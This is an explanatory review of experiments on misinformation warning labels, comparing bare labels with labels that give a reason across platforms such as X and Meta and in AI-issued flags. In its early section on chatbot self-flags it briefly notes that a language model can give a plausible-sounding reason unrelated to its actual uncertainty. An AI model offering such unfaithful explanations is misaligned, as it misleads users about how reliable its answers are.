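# Warning labels that give a reason: whether people trust them more than bare labels, and what follows for AI systems that flag their own unreliable answers

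## What a warning label says and what it means to trust one

A warning label is a short notice that marks a piece of information as false, disputed or uncertain. Social media companies put such labels on their users' posts, and some AI systems now put them on their own answers. The plainest labels give only a verdict. Others add a reason, in the hope that people will take the warning more seriously. Researchers have tested this mainly on misinformation, and their results conflict, partly because "trust" means several different things in these studies. It means something different again when the warning and the information come from the same source.

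### One false claim, with and without a reason

Suppose that on election day somebody posts that the polls in a county close at 5 p.m. They close at 8. A voter who works until six would stay at home if she believed the post. The platform could attach any of these labels:

- a bare label: "False information."
- an explained label with a process reason: "False information. Independent fact-checkers review posts on this platform, and we label those they rate false."
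- an explained label with an item reason: "False information. The county election office lists a closing time of 8 p.m."

A process reason describes how the labelling system works, so the platform can print the same sentence under every label. It may persuade the voter that somebody competent looked at the post, but she still doesn't know when the polls close. An item reason explains what is wrong with this particular post. Here it gives her the correct closing time, which she can confirm with a phone call.

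The line between bare labels and labels that give a reason is not perfectly sharp, because a label can name who made the judgement, such as expert fact-checkers, without describing a procedure or citing a fact. Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs (2024), in *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, compared trust in simple flags with trust in notes that give a reason, and they counted labels of this kind as simple flags. That seems right, since readers can't learn what is wrong with a post from a name alone.

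Now suppose the voter asks a chatbot instead. It answers 5 p.m. and adds a bare self-flag: "This answer may be wrong." An explained self-flag might read: "This answer may be wrong because the page it came from lists the hours for the 2022 election." The reason helps her if it is faithful, meaning that it names what made the model uncertain. But a language model can also write a plausible reason unrelated to its uncertainty, which the system may have estimated in another way, such as by comparing several answers to the same question.

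### Four things that studies measure

Trust is a stated attitude. Researchers show people a label and ask how trustworthy it is, often on a seven-point scale. Belief is separate, and concerns how accurate people think the content is, such as the claim that the polls close at 5 p.m. Reliance is what a person does, so the voter might act on the claim, check it or reject it. Studies of social media often ask instead whether people would share a post, but this stated intention may differ from what they do on a real feed.

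Discernment is how well people separate true items from false ones, so a study can measure it only by including both. A simple measure subtracts average belief in the false items from average belief in the true ones. Suppose a reader rates true posts at 5 out of 7 and false posts at 4, a difference of 1. If labels lower only the false posts' rating, to 3, her discernment doubles. If the labels instead make her suspicious of everything and both ratings fall by a point, she believes false posts less, but her discernment stays at 1.

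One of these measures can easily change without the others. For example, a voter may never have believed the post because she voted at seven in the evening last time. She might rate a label with the item reason 6 for trustworthiness when she would have rated a bare label 4, while her belief in the post stays at the bottom of the scale. Another voter thinks the platform is biased and rates both labels 2, but the item reason still improves his decision because he notices the words "8 p.m.", rings the election office and votes after work.

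Lees, McCarter and Sarno (2022) found something similar when they tested Twitter's old "disputed" tags in *Twitter’s Disputed Tags May Be Ineffective at Reducing Belief in Fake News*. They showed 318 Americans thirty headlines formatted as tweets: ten true, ten false with a bare "disputed" tag, and ten false with no tag. They asked participants to rate each headline's accuracy and how likely they would be to share it. Participants found the tagged and untagged false headlines about equally believable. Democrats were less willing to share the tagged ones, though the tags did not change their belief.

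The abstract reports the sharing effect for Independents too, but in the direct comparison of tagged with untagged false headlines, the difference for Independents was not statistically significant, and Republicans showed almost no difference. The researchers did not preregister the comparison by party. Every participant also saw tags on the same ten headlines, which may have been more believable than the untagged ones to begin with, and that would hide a real effect of the tag.

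Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. A system is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. A person's trust is well calibrated if it rises and falls with how often the system is right. Overreliance means accepting a wrong answer, as the voter does if she believes the chatbot when it says the polls close at 5 p.m. Underreliance means rejecting a right answer, as she would if the polls did close at 5 and the flag put her off. A warning on every answer could prevent overreliance by making people reject right answers too.

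When some false posts carry warnings, people may assume that posts without one have passed a check, and believe them more. This is called the implied truth effect. Measuring it requires a comparison group that sees no labels. Lees and colleagues had no such group, so their experiment can't show whether the tags changed belief in the untagged headlines.

### Why "more trust" changes its meaning in a self-flag

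When a platform labels the 5 p.m. post, the platform wrote the label and someone else wrote the post. The more the voter trusts the label, the less she should believe the post. Higher trust in a correct label is therefore a good result for a study to find, or at least one in the right direction.

The chatbot supplied both the answer and the warning. If the voter later reports that the explanation made her trust it more, her report is ambiguous. She may trust the warning more and call the election office. Or she may trust the answer more, because a system that can point to the page it used looks careful, and stay at home. She may also call the office today but come to trust the system more in general, and so rely more next week on answers that carry no warning. Rated trust can rise or fall whether her decision gets better or worse. To interpret either change, a researcher has to know what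 the person was rating and whether the answer was right.

Someone who thinks a platform is biased can ignore its label and judge the post for herself. But a chatbot's warning comes from the same source as its answer, so someone who thinks the chatbot is unreliable will doubt both.

A fact-checker's item reason can also do more than a chatbot's. A fact-checker who labels the post knows the right closing time and can state it. A chatbot that had the right time would normally have given it as the answer, so its reason can usually only show where the doubt comes from, such as an old page or two sources that disagree. A reader who accepts the fact-checker's reason ends up with a correct belief, while one who accepts the chatbot's reason still has to do the checking herself.

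### From "disputed" tags to notes with reasons

Facebook announced its first flag for false news in December 2016. According to a critique on the personal site Subpixel Space, the flag was a bar with a red triangle and the words "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". It went live in early March 2017 (Morris, 2017, *Facebook ‘Disputed News’ Tag Goes Live*). The flag named who disputed a story but didn't explain why.

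Facebook dropped the disputed flag that December. Lyons, a product manager at the company, wrote in *Replacing Disputed Flags With Related Articles* (2017) that a strong image such as a red flag might entrench the beliefs it was meant to correct. The replacement, Related Articles, placed fact-checkers' articles next to the false story, and Lyons reported that people shared such stories less than they did under the old flag. She gave no figures, and a drop in sharing doesn't establish a drop in belief. Lees and colleagues cite several later studies that found little evidence of entrenchment. The change also had a practical advantage unrelated to how people respond to reasons. The old flag required two fact-checkers and the new format only one, so Facebook could act faster (Associated Press, *Facebook changing how it identifies 'fake news' stories*, 2017).

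Facebook's fact-checking programme later combined the two approaches. Its warning label links to the fact-checker's article, and the company also shows the post to fewer people, according to PolitiFact, a fact-checking organisation that took part. Readers see the verdict immediately but have to click to read the reason for it.

Twitter went through a similar sequence a few years later. In May 2020 it introduced labels for misleading, disputed and unverified claims about COVID-19, according to the German broadcaster DW. The same month it put a "Get the facts" link under Donald Trump's tweets about mail-in ballots, as PolitiFact reported at the time. The word "disputed" did badly when Twitter tested it on a small focus group, whose members wanted to know who was disputing the claim, a Twitter design director recalled in The Star's *What's in a tag?* (2021).

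Late in 2021 Twitter redesigned its warning labels, with different messages for different kinds of misleading tweet. According to company figures published by Social Media Today, the click rate on the labels rose from 3% to 3.5%, while shares of the labelled tweets fell by 10% and likes by 15%. Twitter changed the colours along with the wording, so the whole drop can't be attributed to the added context. Colour evidently mattered, because the company also found that labels that were too eye-catching led people to retweet and reply more, as NBC New York's *Twitter Rolls Out Redesigned Misinformation Warning Labels* reports. If a label keeps its reason behind a link, a 3.5% click rate means that more than 96% of displays end without anyone opening the explanation, and for those readers the label is close to a bare one.

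By then Twitter had also begun to put the reason into the label itself. In January 2021 it launched a pilot called Birdwatch, in which users wrote notes adding context to tweets they thought misleading (The Washington Times, 2021). The feature is now called Community Notes, and the platform is now X. A note appears under a fixed heading to the effect that readers added context. The text below the heading is about the particular post, so it is an item reason in the terms used above.

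### Which platforms use which labels in 2026

On X, volunteers write the notes and other volunteers rate them. An algorithm discounts the part of each rating that political leaning would predict, so a note reaches the public only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford (2025), in *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X*, analysed data up to June 2026 and found that about 10% of notes were appearing on posts, a share that had been falling since May 2024. Most of the rest never got enough ratings from a sufficiently mixed group.

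X has accepted automated submissions to Community Notes since July 2025, and eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026, according to the trade publication Indicator. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* explains that human volunteers still rate the AI-written notes. In these notes, the AI system comments on somebody else's post, so they are not self-flags, and a reader who trusts the note should doubt the post.

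TikTok and YouTube have launched similar features. YouTube began testing viewers' notes in the United States in 2024. Its help page, *Write notes on videos*, describes a comparable rule, under which a note may appear below a video once many people with a broad range of perspectives have rated it helpful.

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, stopped adding new fact-check labels in the United States in April 2025 and switched to community notes. It has kept professional fact-checkers elsewhere. In September 2026 it began testing notes in sixteen Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America, but the public there can't see them yet and fact-checking continues for now, according to *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America* (Buenos Aires Times, 2026). Meta hopes notes will eventually replace the fact-checking programme. Its Oversight Board, which it funds to review moderation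 decisions, had warned in March that notes were not an adequate substitute outside the United States.

Meta's fact-check labels and community notes differ in more than whether they show a reason. Mündges (2026) points out in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* that a "false" rating from fact-checkers reduces a post's reach, while a note does not. He adds that Meta prints the notes in a smaller font and hides part of the text behind a "more" link, so users may read only part of the reason even when the label gives one specific to the post. Software also copies a fact-check label onto duplicates of a debunked claim, while each copy of a post needs its own note. Mündges compares about 50,000 notes in the United States over a year and a half with 49.34 million items with fact-check labels in the European Union in 2025 alone. The markets differ in size,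 but duplicates probably account for most of that gap.

By contrast, a Meta spokesperson told Indicator that on a given day the company puts notes on twice as many American posts as it used to label under the fact-checking programme. Mündges knew of no public data on the scale of that programme that could be used to check this. Even if Meta's count is right, the notes seem to appear on different posts from the ones fact-checkers choose. Indicator looked at Instagram posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025 and found a note on 3.0% of them, compared with 20.5% on X. The posts without notes included false claims about children's vaccines and about voter fraud in New York's mayoral election. If the implied truth effect occurs on real feeds, it would do harm through posts like these.

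## An experiment in which explained labels were trusted more

X relies on notes that give a reason specific to the post, and Meta has switched to them in the United States. One argument for the change would be that people trust such notes more than bare flags. Drolsbach and colleagues tested this between April and June 2023. They recruited 1,810 Americans, about half of whom preferred Joe Biden to Donald Trump, and showed them all the same 36 posts from X. Half the posts were misleading, and each half included six posts that suited Republicans, six that suited Democrats and six that were politically neutral. The researchers removed the authors' names and the like and share counts.

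They assigned each participant at random to one of four conditions:

- no labels
- an expert flag on every misleading post, attributing the verdict to expert fact-checkers
- a community flag on every misleading post, attributing the same verdict to community fact-checkers
- a community note on every misleading post, explaining what was wrong with it

Both flags are bare labels. The notes were real ones from X. The eighteen posts that were not misleading never carried a label.

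Participants rated how misleading each post was, how likely they would be to share it and, if it had a label, how trustworthy the label was. The researchers converted these seven-point ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. Below, a "point" is one hundredth of that scale, so one step on the seven-point scale is about 17 points.

### A small gain in trust, and who gained

Average trust was 0.59 for expert flags, 0.57 for community flags and 0.63 for community notes. After allowing for differences between participants and between posts, the researchers estimated that replacing an expert flag with a community note raised trust by 4.8 points. The 95% confidence interval is 4.2 to 5.5, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is less than a third of one step on the seven-point scale.

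Biden supporters rated the notes at 0.68 and Trump supporters at 0.58. The gain over expert flags was 4.5 to 7.4 points for Biden supporters and 2.3 to 4.2 points for Trump supporters, depending on which side a post favoured. It was smallest when Trump supporters read a note on a misleading post that favoured their own side.

The researchers also asked people in the three label conditions how much they relied on fact-checks in general. Among those who said they relied on them little, trust in notes was only 0.5 points higher than trust in expert flags, a difference that was not statistically significant. The extra trust came mostly from people who already gave fact-checks some weight, which is discouraging for a platform that hopes adding reasons will win over people who ignore fact-checks.

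### Why better detection hardly improved discernment

Even without labels, participants could tell the two kinds of post apart fairly well. On average, they rated misleading posts 0.73 for misleadingness and the others 0.44. All three labels widened this gap. The table shows how many points each label moved the ratings compared with no labels.

| Label | Misleading posts (labelled) | Other posts (unlabelled) | Overall discernment |
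|---|---|---|---|
| Expert flag | +7.1 | −5.2 | +6.1 |
| Community flag | +6.0 | −5.1 | +5.5 |
| Community note | +9.6 | −3.2 | +6.4 |

Notes were clearly better than expert flags at helping people recognise the misleading posts, which were the ones with labels. Notes produced an improvement of 9.6 points, compared with 7.1 for flags. But discernment also improves when people become less suspicious of posts that are not misleading, and on these unlabelled posts flags produced the larger improvement, 5.2 points compared with 3.2. Because there were equal numbers of both kinds of post, the overall improvement is the average of the two, which is 6.4 points for notes and about 6.1 for flags. That difference was not statistically significant.

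The change on the unlabelled posts is an implied truth effect. It counts as an improvement here only because every misleading post had a label, so people were right to trust posts without one. On a real feed, many false posts have no label, and the same habit would lead people to believe them. The weaker effect of notes on unlabelled posts may therefore be an advantage in practice, even though it lowered the notes' score here. The experiment couldn't test this, because nobody in the label conditions saw a misleading post without a label.

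The results also show that trust in a label is only loosely connected to belief about the post. When Trump supporters read misleading posts that suited their side, notes raised their trust in the label by only 2.3 points more than expert flags did, but improved their detection of those posts by 4.5 points more. With misleading posts that favoured the other side, notes raised trust by 4.5 points among Biden supporters and 4.0 among Trump supporters, yet neither group became significantly better at detecting the posts. Both groups were probably already inclined to think these posts misleading, so the reason made them trust the label more without changing what they thought of the post.

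### How a second experiment isolated the effect of the reason

Unlike a community flag, a community note gives a reason but no explicit verdict. To separate the effects of these two differences, Drolsbach and colleagues ran a second experiment with 675 people. Half saw the notes as before, and half saw the same notes together with the community flag.

On average the added flag made no difference to trust, because it lowered trust in the notes by 2.6 points among Biden supporters and raised it by 2.5 points among Trump supporters. The flag did improve discernment by 1.66 points. The researchers suggest that a note without a verdict may make readers feel that the judgement is up to them.

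The researchers then added the results of the two experiments to estimate the difference between a flag alone and the same flag with a reason. The first experiment measured the change when a note replaced a community flag, and the second measured the change when the flag returned alongside the note. For discernment, the changes were 0.9 points (6.4 minus 5.5) and 1.66 points, and the researchers report a combined effect of 2.51. For trust, they report 5.35 points. Adding the published averages for trust gives about 6.0 instead, so the estimate depends somewhat on how one does the sum, but either figure is about a third of a step on the seven-point scale.

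So the reason seems to help discernment more than the first experiment suggested. In that experiment, people who saw notes got a reason but no plain verdict, and the two differences partly offset each other. A platform can print both the verdict and the reason.

The calculation assumes that adding the flag would have had the same effect on the people in the first experiment as on those in the second. That is plausible, because the researchers recruited both groups in the same way. But they never randomly assigned people to see either a flag alone or a flag with a reason, which would have been a more direct test.

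### Whether the reason explains the extra trust

Drolsbach and colleagues conclude that people trusted the notes more because they gave a reason, not because fellow users had written them. Their main evidence is that people trusted community flags slightly less than expert flags, so the community source was no advantage in itself. The comparison between community flags and community notes also supports their conclusion, since both come from the same source.

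But they did not test an expert note that gave a reason. People might trust such a note as much as a community note. Or those who think professional fact-checkers are biased might dismiss the fact-checkers' reasons along with their verdicts, but consider a reason from other users. Augenstein, Bakker and colleagues (2025) point out in *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* that fact-checkers' labels could use a similar format to notes, and call for a direct comparison of the two approaches.

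In *Trust the crowd*, Vu and Saling (2026) showed 102 X users six invented posts about homelessness, four of them false, and then a correction for each. Half the participants saw the corrections as community notes, which ordinary users write, and half saw them as posts from the fact-checking account of the news agency Reuters. Average belief in the false posts fell from 55.0 to 47.4 out of 100 with the community notes and from 55.4 to 49.2 with the Reuters posts. The two reductions did not differ significantly, which suggests that experts' reasons can change beliefs about as well as those of ordinary users. But with about fifty people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference. Vu and Saling didn't ask how much people trusted the corrections, so they can't say whether an expert's reason earns the same trust as an ordinary user's.

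Other features of the notes might account for some of the trust that Drolsbach and colleagues attribute to the reason. Notes on X usually link to outside sources, and a link may reassure people who never open it. The type of source seems to matter, because *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks* reports that notes get better ratings when they cite unbiased sources. One could count the link as part of the reason, but a platform that adds an explanation without a link may not see the same gain.

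The trust question was also worded differently between conditions, referring to an expert or community "fact-check" in some and a "textual community note" in others. Drolsbach and colleagues cite a survey in which 70% of Republicans said that fact-checkers were biased, so avoiding the term "fact-check" may have slightly increased trust in the notes.

Participants in all three label conditions had read a general explanation of where the labels came from. Even the people who saw bare flags therefore had something like a process reason, though it was in the instructions and not on the label. The experiment comes closer to measuring the value of adding an item reason for people who already know roughly how the system works. The gain might be different for someone who sees an unexplained flag in a feed.

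The quality of the notes matters too. The researchers used only notes that people who usually disagree had already rated helpful. The result is a reasonable guide to the notes that X displays, but unscreened reasons may well be trusted less.

Finally, every label in the experiment was correct, so trusting the labels more was always right. Drolsbach and colleagues acknowledge that real warnings are sometimes wrong. A clear and specific reason could also make people trust a mistaken label more, and their results can't rule this out.

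### Explanations taken from professional fact-checkers

An earlier experiment did compare experts' verdicts with and without a reason. In *Does Explanation Matter?*, Barman and Conlan (2023) showed each of 348 Americans the same ten headlines about COVID-19. Three were true and had no flag. Of the seven false ones, two had no flag, two had a bare flag stating that a fact-checker disputed the claim, and three had the same flag with an explanation copied from a fact-checker's website and a link to it. Participants used five-point scales to rate how accurate the headlines were, how likely they were to share them, and how trustworthy the flags were.

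Participants rated the explained flags as more trustworthy than the bare ones (p = 0.00026). Both kinds of flag reduced belief in false headlines. But if anything, participants rated the headlines with explained flags as slightly more accurate than those with bare flags (p = 0.049), and they were about equally unwilling to share either.

This doesn't mean that the explanation backfired, because the two kinds of flag appeared on different headlines, and Barman and Conlan do not report switching them between participants. With only two headlines in one group and three in the other, a single plausible headline could produce a difference this small. The higher trust in explained flags might also depend partly on which headlines carried them. The experiment adds some support to the idea that experts' reasons also raise trust in flags, but gives no sign that they further reduce belief in the headlines.

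It also fits what Drolsbach and colleagues found among people who rarely rely on fact-checks. More conservative participants trusted both kinds of flag less, and explaining the flags did not noticeably weaken the link between ideology and trust (the correlation was −0.37 for explained flags and −0.34 for bare ones).

Explanations may matter more when a false claim is easy to believe. *Reducing Misinformation Credibility* (Mena, 2025) found in an online experiment that explanations made warning labels more effective against misinformation with high message credibility, meaning content that seems believable in itself. The false closing time in the earlier example is one such claim. Nothing about "5 p.m." looks wrong, so a voter who doubts a bare flag has little else to go on, whereas a label that says "8 p.m." gives her something to check. If she already thinks a post is absurd, a reason adds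 little. This would also explain why notes in the experiment by Drolsbach and colleagues improved detection of neutral posts and posts that suited the reader's own side, but not of posts that favoured the other side.

Mena also found that people thought explained labels were more informative, and that explained labels helped them remember which organisation had checked the claim. Both effects could be useful even if trust stayed the same. A reader who remembers the organisation can look it up later, although that won't help much if she distrusts it.

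### Why studies of real posts can't compare explained and bare labels

In all these experiments, researchers showed people a label and then asked about it. On X, many people scroll past labels. Studies of real posts can show whether notes change what people do there.

Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, followed 40,078 posts on X from the spring of 2023 with proposed notes. X displayed a note on 6,757 of them. The researchers compared each of these with a weighted average of posts whose notes were never displayed, choosing the weights to match the noted post's reposts, likes, replies and views up to the moment its note appeared. They used any gap that opened afterwards to estimate the note's effect. Over the next 48 hours, noted posts gained 46.1% fewer reposts and 44.1% fewer likes than they otherwise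 would have. Over a post's whole life, the reduction in reposts was only 11.6%, because many people had shared it before the note appeared.

A larger study reached a similar conclusion by a different method. Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2026), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)*, collected data on 237,180 posts from October 2022 to June 2024. They matched posts that had notes with similar posts that had none, and compared how reposting changed in the two groups once the notes appeared. Notes reduced the reposts made after they appeared by 61.2%, but total reposts by only 14.9%. The typical note appeared about 18 hours after the post, while the average noted post received half of its first 36 hours' reposts within 6.25 hours. The researchers estimate that showing every note two hours after posting would have cut total reposts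 by 52.3%.

This delay may help explain a less favourable result from 2024. *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* reports no evidence that introducing the feature reduced overall engagement with misleading tweets. A note can work well on the people who see it but appear too late to change total engagement much.

Notes also affect the people who wrote the posts. Chuai and colleagues found that a note raised an author's odds of deleting the post by 94.3%. In another study, authors were 32% more likely to delete posts with public notes than posts with only private ones, according to the University of Rochester, which attributes the difference to being called out by peers. A note can embarrass an author who doesn't accept the reason it gives, and a reader might decline to repost out of similar embarrassment.

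None of these field studies can separate the effect of the reason from the effect of the warning itself. The two large ones compared posts carrying explained labels with posts that had no visible label, so the reduction combines both effects. A bare flag might also have reduced reposts by 46%, or by much less.

The closest thing to evidence on this point is an exploratory analysis in which Slaughter and colleagues compared the effects of different notes. Engagement fell more on posts whose notes were moderately long or written in simpler language, which would make sense if people read the reasons and were persuaded by them. But writers may produce clearer notes for posts that are easier to refute, and the researchers warn against treating these associations as causal. To find out what the reason adds, X would have to randomly assign users to see either the full note or a bare flag on the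 same post.

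## Experiments in which a reason added no trust, and what explains the difference

Drolsbach and colleagues and Barman and Conlan found that people trusted labels slightly more when the labels gave a reason. Other researchers who compared bare and explained labels found no gain in trust, or a loss. In the two experiments that found a gain, humans wrote the reasons, which explained what was wrong with each post. In the others, the labels supposedly came from an AI system, and the reason was a description of the system or a chart of scores. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement, and researchers have tested only some of them directly.

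### A process reason repeated on every label

In *Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?*, Epstein, Foppiani and colleagues (2021) showed 1,473 American social media users twenty headlines each, ten true and ten false, formatted as posts. Participants rated how likely they would be to share each one on a six-point scale. Some saw no labels. Others saw a bare label on every false headline and on no true ones. The label attributed the verdict to an imaginary system that combined AI with ratings from ordinary users. The rest saw the same label with an explanation of how the system worked, and the explanation was the same each time.

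Without labels, participants' willingness to share was 0.267 scale points higher for true headlines than for false ones. Bare labels widened this gap by 0.135 points and explained labels by 0.217, so both improved discernment in sharing. The difference between the two kinds of label was not statistically significant (p = 0.110). In this Bayesian analysis, that figure means the probability under the model that the explanation helped was about 89%. This is suggestive, but the researchers say a larger study is needed to settle the question.

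After the headlines, participants answered six questions about whether the labels seemed competent, well-meaning and honest. Their trust did not differ significantly between bare and explained labels (p = 0.33). The explanation also did not significantly change how helpful they found the labels or how well they thought the labels helped them understand the system. They were slightly more likely to say that explained labels gave them new information (p = 0.067).

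Oddly, explaining the system didn't make people feel they understood it better, but the experiment's design may be the reason. Everyone who saw labels had read a description of the system before starting, so the experiment tested whether it helps to repeat a process reason on each label. Many participants also didn't notice which kind of label they had seen. When the researchers asked afterwards, people who had seen bare labels were more likely to remember labels with an explanation than labels without one. A process reason might help more when someone sees an unfamiliar label in a feed and has never read how it works.

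The extra discernment may have come from the true headlines, which had no label. If the published estimates use false headlines as the baseline, which is the usual choice, both labels reduced willingness to share false headlines by about the same amount (0.155 for bare labels and 0.161 for explained ones). The explanation's advantage then came from making people slightly more willing to share true headlines. Perhaps reminding people how the system worked made them trust unlabeled headlines more. That would be a form of the implied truth effect, and it would be helpful only because this system labeled every false headline.

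The explanation improved discernment more among participants who were older, more conservative or less educated, or who did worse on a test of reflective thinking. This is more encouraging than the finding by Drolsbach and colleagues that reasons hardly raised trust among people who rarely rely on fact-checks, because it suggests that an explanation could help people even if it does not raise their trust. However, Epstein and colleagues examined six traits, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

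A process reason also costs almost nothing to add, so even a small benefit might justify it.

### Charts of scores that lowered trust

Seo, Xiong and Lee published an earlier experiment on AI labels in 2019, and Seo (2023), in *Empirical Studies on Platform-Driven and User-Initiated Methods for Misinformation Correction*, gives the detailed results. They showed 624 people in the United States eight political headlines, four of them false, after removing the names of the news sites. Depending on the group, the false headlines had one of the following:

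- no label
- a label naming two fact-checking sites, Snopes and PolitiFact
- a bare label saying that a machine learning algorithm disputed the headline
- the same machine label with a bar chart, which scored the source, the content and the picture from 0 to 100%

The chart counts as an item reason because it was about the particular headline. But it gave only scores, which the researchers had made up.

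They measured discernment with a statistic from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

H is the share of false headlines that a reader rejects as false, and FA (for "false alarm") is the share of true headlines that she rejects as false. The function z converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A reader who rejects 84% of false headlines and 50% of true ones therefore has a d′ of about 1. If she rejects both kinds equally often, her d′ is 0, no matter how many headlines she rejects.

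Average d′ was 1.20 without labels, 1.26 with the bare machine label, 1.33 with the fact-checkers' label and 1.41 with the chart. Only the chart was significantly better than no label, and only just (p = 0.048). Seo reports no test of the chart against the bare machine label. That difference (0.15) probably would not have been significant, because it is smaller than the difference between the chart and no label (0.21) and the groups were about the same size.

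The labels ranked differently on trust, and few people trusted the label that helped most. The share of participants who said they trusted the label "a lot" or "a great deal" was 30.6% for the fact-checkers' label, 11.9% for the machine label with a chart and 7.5% for the bare machine label. The gap between the two machine labels is about six people, which could easily be chance.

*Reliability Matters* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2024) followed this up with three larger experiments on 2,692 people in total. Participants rated the accuracy of 24 news items about COVID-19, half of them false. Every false item carried a label saying that an AI system disputed it. Some participants saw only this label, and others also saw a bar chart that scored the item's content, source and user comments from 1 to 5. The chart showed either credibility in blue bars or falsity in red bars. Participants then rated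 their trust in the AI system on a seven-point scale.

| Experiment | Participants | Bare label | With credibility chart | With falsity chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 710 | 5.51 | 5.23 | not tested |
| 2 | 1,014 | 5.49 | 4.98 | 5.18 |
| 3 | 968 | 5.10 | 4.73 | 4.77 |

Trust was significantly lower with a chart in every comparison, by between 0.28 and 0.51 of a step.

The charts did not improve discernment either. In the first experiment, the credibility chart made people rate all the news as slightly less accurate, but the drop was statistically significant only for the true items. In the second, the falsity chart reduced belief in false items from 3.17 to 2.89 out of 7, but belief in true items also fell, from 5.48 to 5.33, and the gap between the two did not change significantly.

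Seo and colleagues suggest that participants learned from the charts what to look for, such as a doubtful source, and then applied the same test to items without a label. When one of those items seemed doubtful, they concluded that the system had missed it, although the system had missed nothing. This is the reverse of the implied truth effect, because the absence of a label did not reassure people. It might also explain the loss of trust, since a system that seems to miss false news looks less competent.

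The researchers attribute the lower trust to familiarity, since the bare label resembled the one on Facebook, while the charts were new to everyone. Familiarity may have contributed, but community notes were also fairly new when Drolsbach and colleagues found that people trusted them more than plain flags.

A simpler explanation is that the charts gave poor reasons. The researchers assigned the scores arbitrarily, so Twitter as a source might get 1 out of 5 under one item and 5 under another. Each chart also included one high score and two low ones. The high score contradicted the warning in the credibility version, and the two low scores contradicted it in the falsity version. People still believed false items less with the falsity chart than with the credibility chart, which suggests that many responded to the red bars and the word "false" without studying the scores.

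Exclusions may also have made the groups less comparable. Participants who saw charts had to answer three extra comprehension questions, and the researchers excluded anyone who failed the test. In the first experiment, this left 413 people with the bare label and 297 with the chart. If the harder test removed careless participants who tend to give high ratings, it would have lowered average trust in the chart groups whatever the charts showed.

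Adding a reason lowered trust only in the 2024 experiments, which makes it more likely that something about their particular charts or groups caused the loss. Seo and colleagues describe their result as agreeing with the 2019 experiment and the one by Epstein and colleagues, but neither of those found a loss of trust.

### Labels that work on people who distrust fact-checkers

A label may still work even if giving a reason doesn't raise trust in it. Martel and Rand (2024), in *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*, combined 21 experiments in which 14,133 Americans saw true and false news posts. Some saw no labels, and others saw fact-checkers' labels on most of the false posts. According to *Online Fact-Checker Labels Work* (2024), the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's summary of the research, the labels reduced belief in false headlines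 by 27.6% and willingness to share them by 24.6%. Among people with little trust in fact-checkers, the reductions were 12.9% and 16.7%.

So trust makes a difference, especially to belief, but labels have a substantial effect without it. Martel and Rand suggest several reasons. People may accept that a particular headline is false while remaining sceptical of fact-checkers in general, or may trust fact-checkers' skill but not their choice of what to check. Some Republicans may say they distrust fact-checkers mainly to express loyalty to their party. People may also worry that sharing something with a warning label will hurt their reputation.

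The remaining possibility is that a warning prompts people to look harder at the headline and notice what is wrong with it. If so, readers given a bare label find a reason themselves, and printing the reason would help most when the flaw is hard to see. That fits Mena's finding that explanations made labels more effective against believable misinformation.

### The results side by side

This table covers the experiments that compared a label giving a reason with a bare label.

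| Study | Reason added | System accuracy | Trust, compared with bare label | Discernment, compared with bare label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drolsbach and colleagues | Item reason written by X users, usually with a link | Always right | Higher by 4.8 points out of 100 | No significant difference |
| Barman and Conlan | Item reason from fact-checkers, with a link | Flags always right, but some false headlines had none | Higher | Not reported; belief in flagged headlines no lower |
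| Epstein and colleagues | Process reason | Always right | No significant difference | Slightly higher, not significant |
| Seo, on the 2019 experiment | Item reason as made-up scores | Always right | 11.9% v 7.5% with high trust, no test reported | d′ of 1.41 v 1.26, no test reported |
| Seo and colleagues | Item reason as made-up scores | Always right, though sometimes described as unreliable | Lower in all three experiments | No significant improvement overall |

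No label in these experiments was wrong, so differences in accuracy can't explain why the results disagree. The studies that found more trust also found little evidence that the added reason improved discernment. The best evidence that it does is Drolsbach and colleagues' combined estimate from two experiments.

The researchers also asked about trust in different ways, which could explain part of the disagreement. Drolsbach and colleagues asked participants to rate the label on each post as they read it. Epstein and colleagues and Seo and colleagues asked once, at the end, about the labels or the AI system in general. A voter who reads a label saying that the county office lists a closing time of 8 p.m. has a good reason to trust that label, but less reason to change her view of a system that has also labelled many other posts.

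### Features that researchers have varied directly

The two studies that found a gain in trust used labels from fact-checkers or ordinary users, while the others used labels from AI systems. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (Horne, 2024) tested whether the issuer matters by showing 2,049 American Facebook or Twitter users eight posts, four of them false. The false posts carried either no label or a bare label from the platform, other users, fact-checkers or an AI tool. Participants rated how much they trusted the information in each post, a measure closer to belief in the post than to trust in the label.

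All four labels reduced this rating. On a scale from −1 to +1, the reduction was 0.16 for AI, 0.13 for fact-checkers, 0.12 for other users and 0.11 for the platform. The differences between issuers were not statistically significant after Horne corrected for the number of comparisons. Among people who distrusted news organisations, however, AI labels worked better than all the others, with about twice the effect of fact-checkers' labels.

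This contrasts with the 2019 experiment, in which people trusted fact-checkers' labels far more than machine labels. The two results are compatible, because a label can change belief without earning much trust. Attitudes to AI may also have changed between 2018, when Seo, Xiong and Lee collected their data, and May 2023, when Horne did. Neither study shows whether the same reason earns more trust from one issuer than from another. To test that, researchers would have to print identical reasons under different issuers' names.

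Telling people how reliable an AI system was affected their trust about twice as much as adding a chart did. In their third experiment, Seo and colleagues told participants that the system was "pretty reliable" before one half of the items and "pretty unreliable" before the other half. Average trust was 5.21 with the favourable description and 4.52 with the unfavourable one, a difference of 0.69. The favourable description also raised belief in the true items, probably because people worried less about false news that the system had missed.

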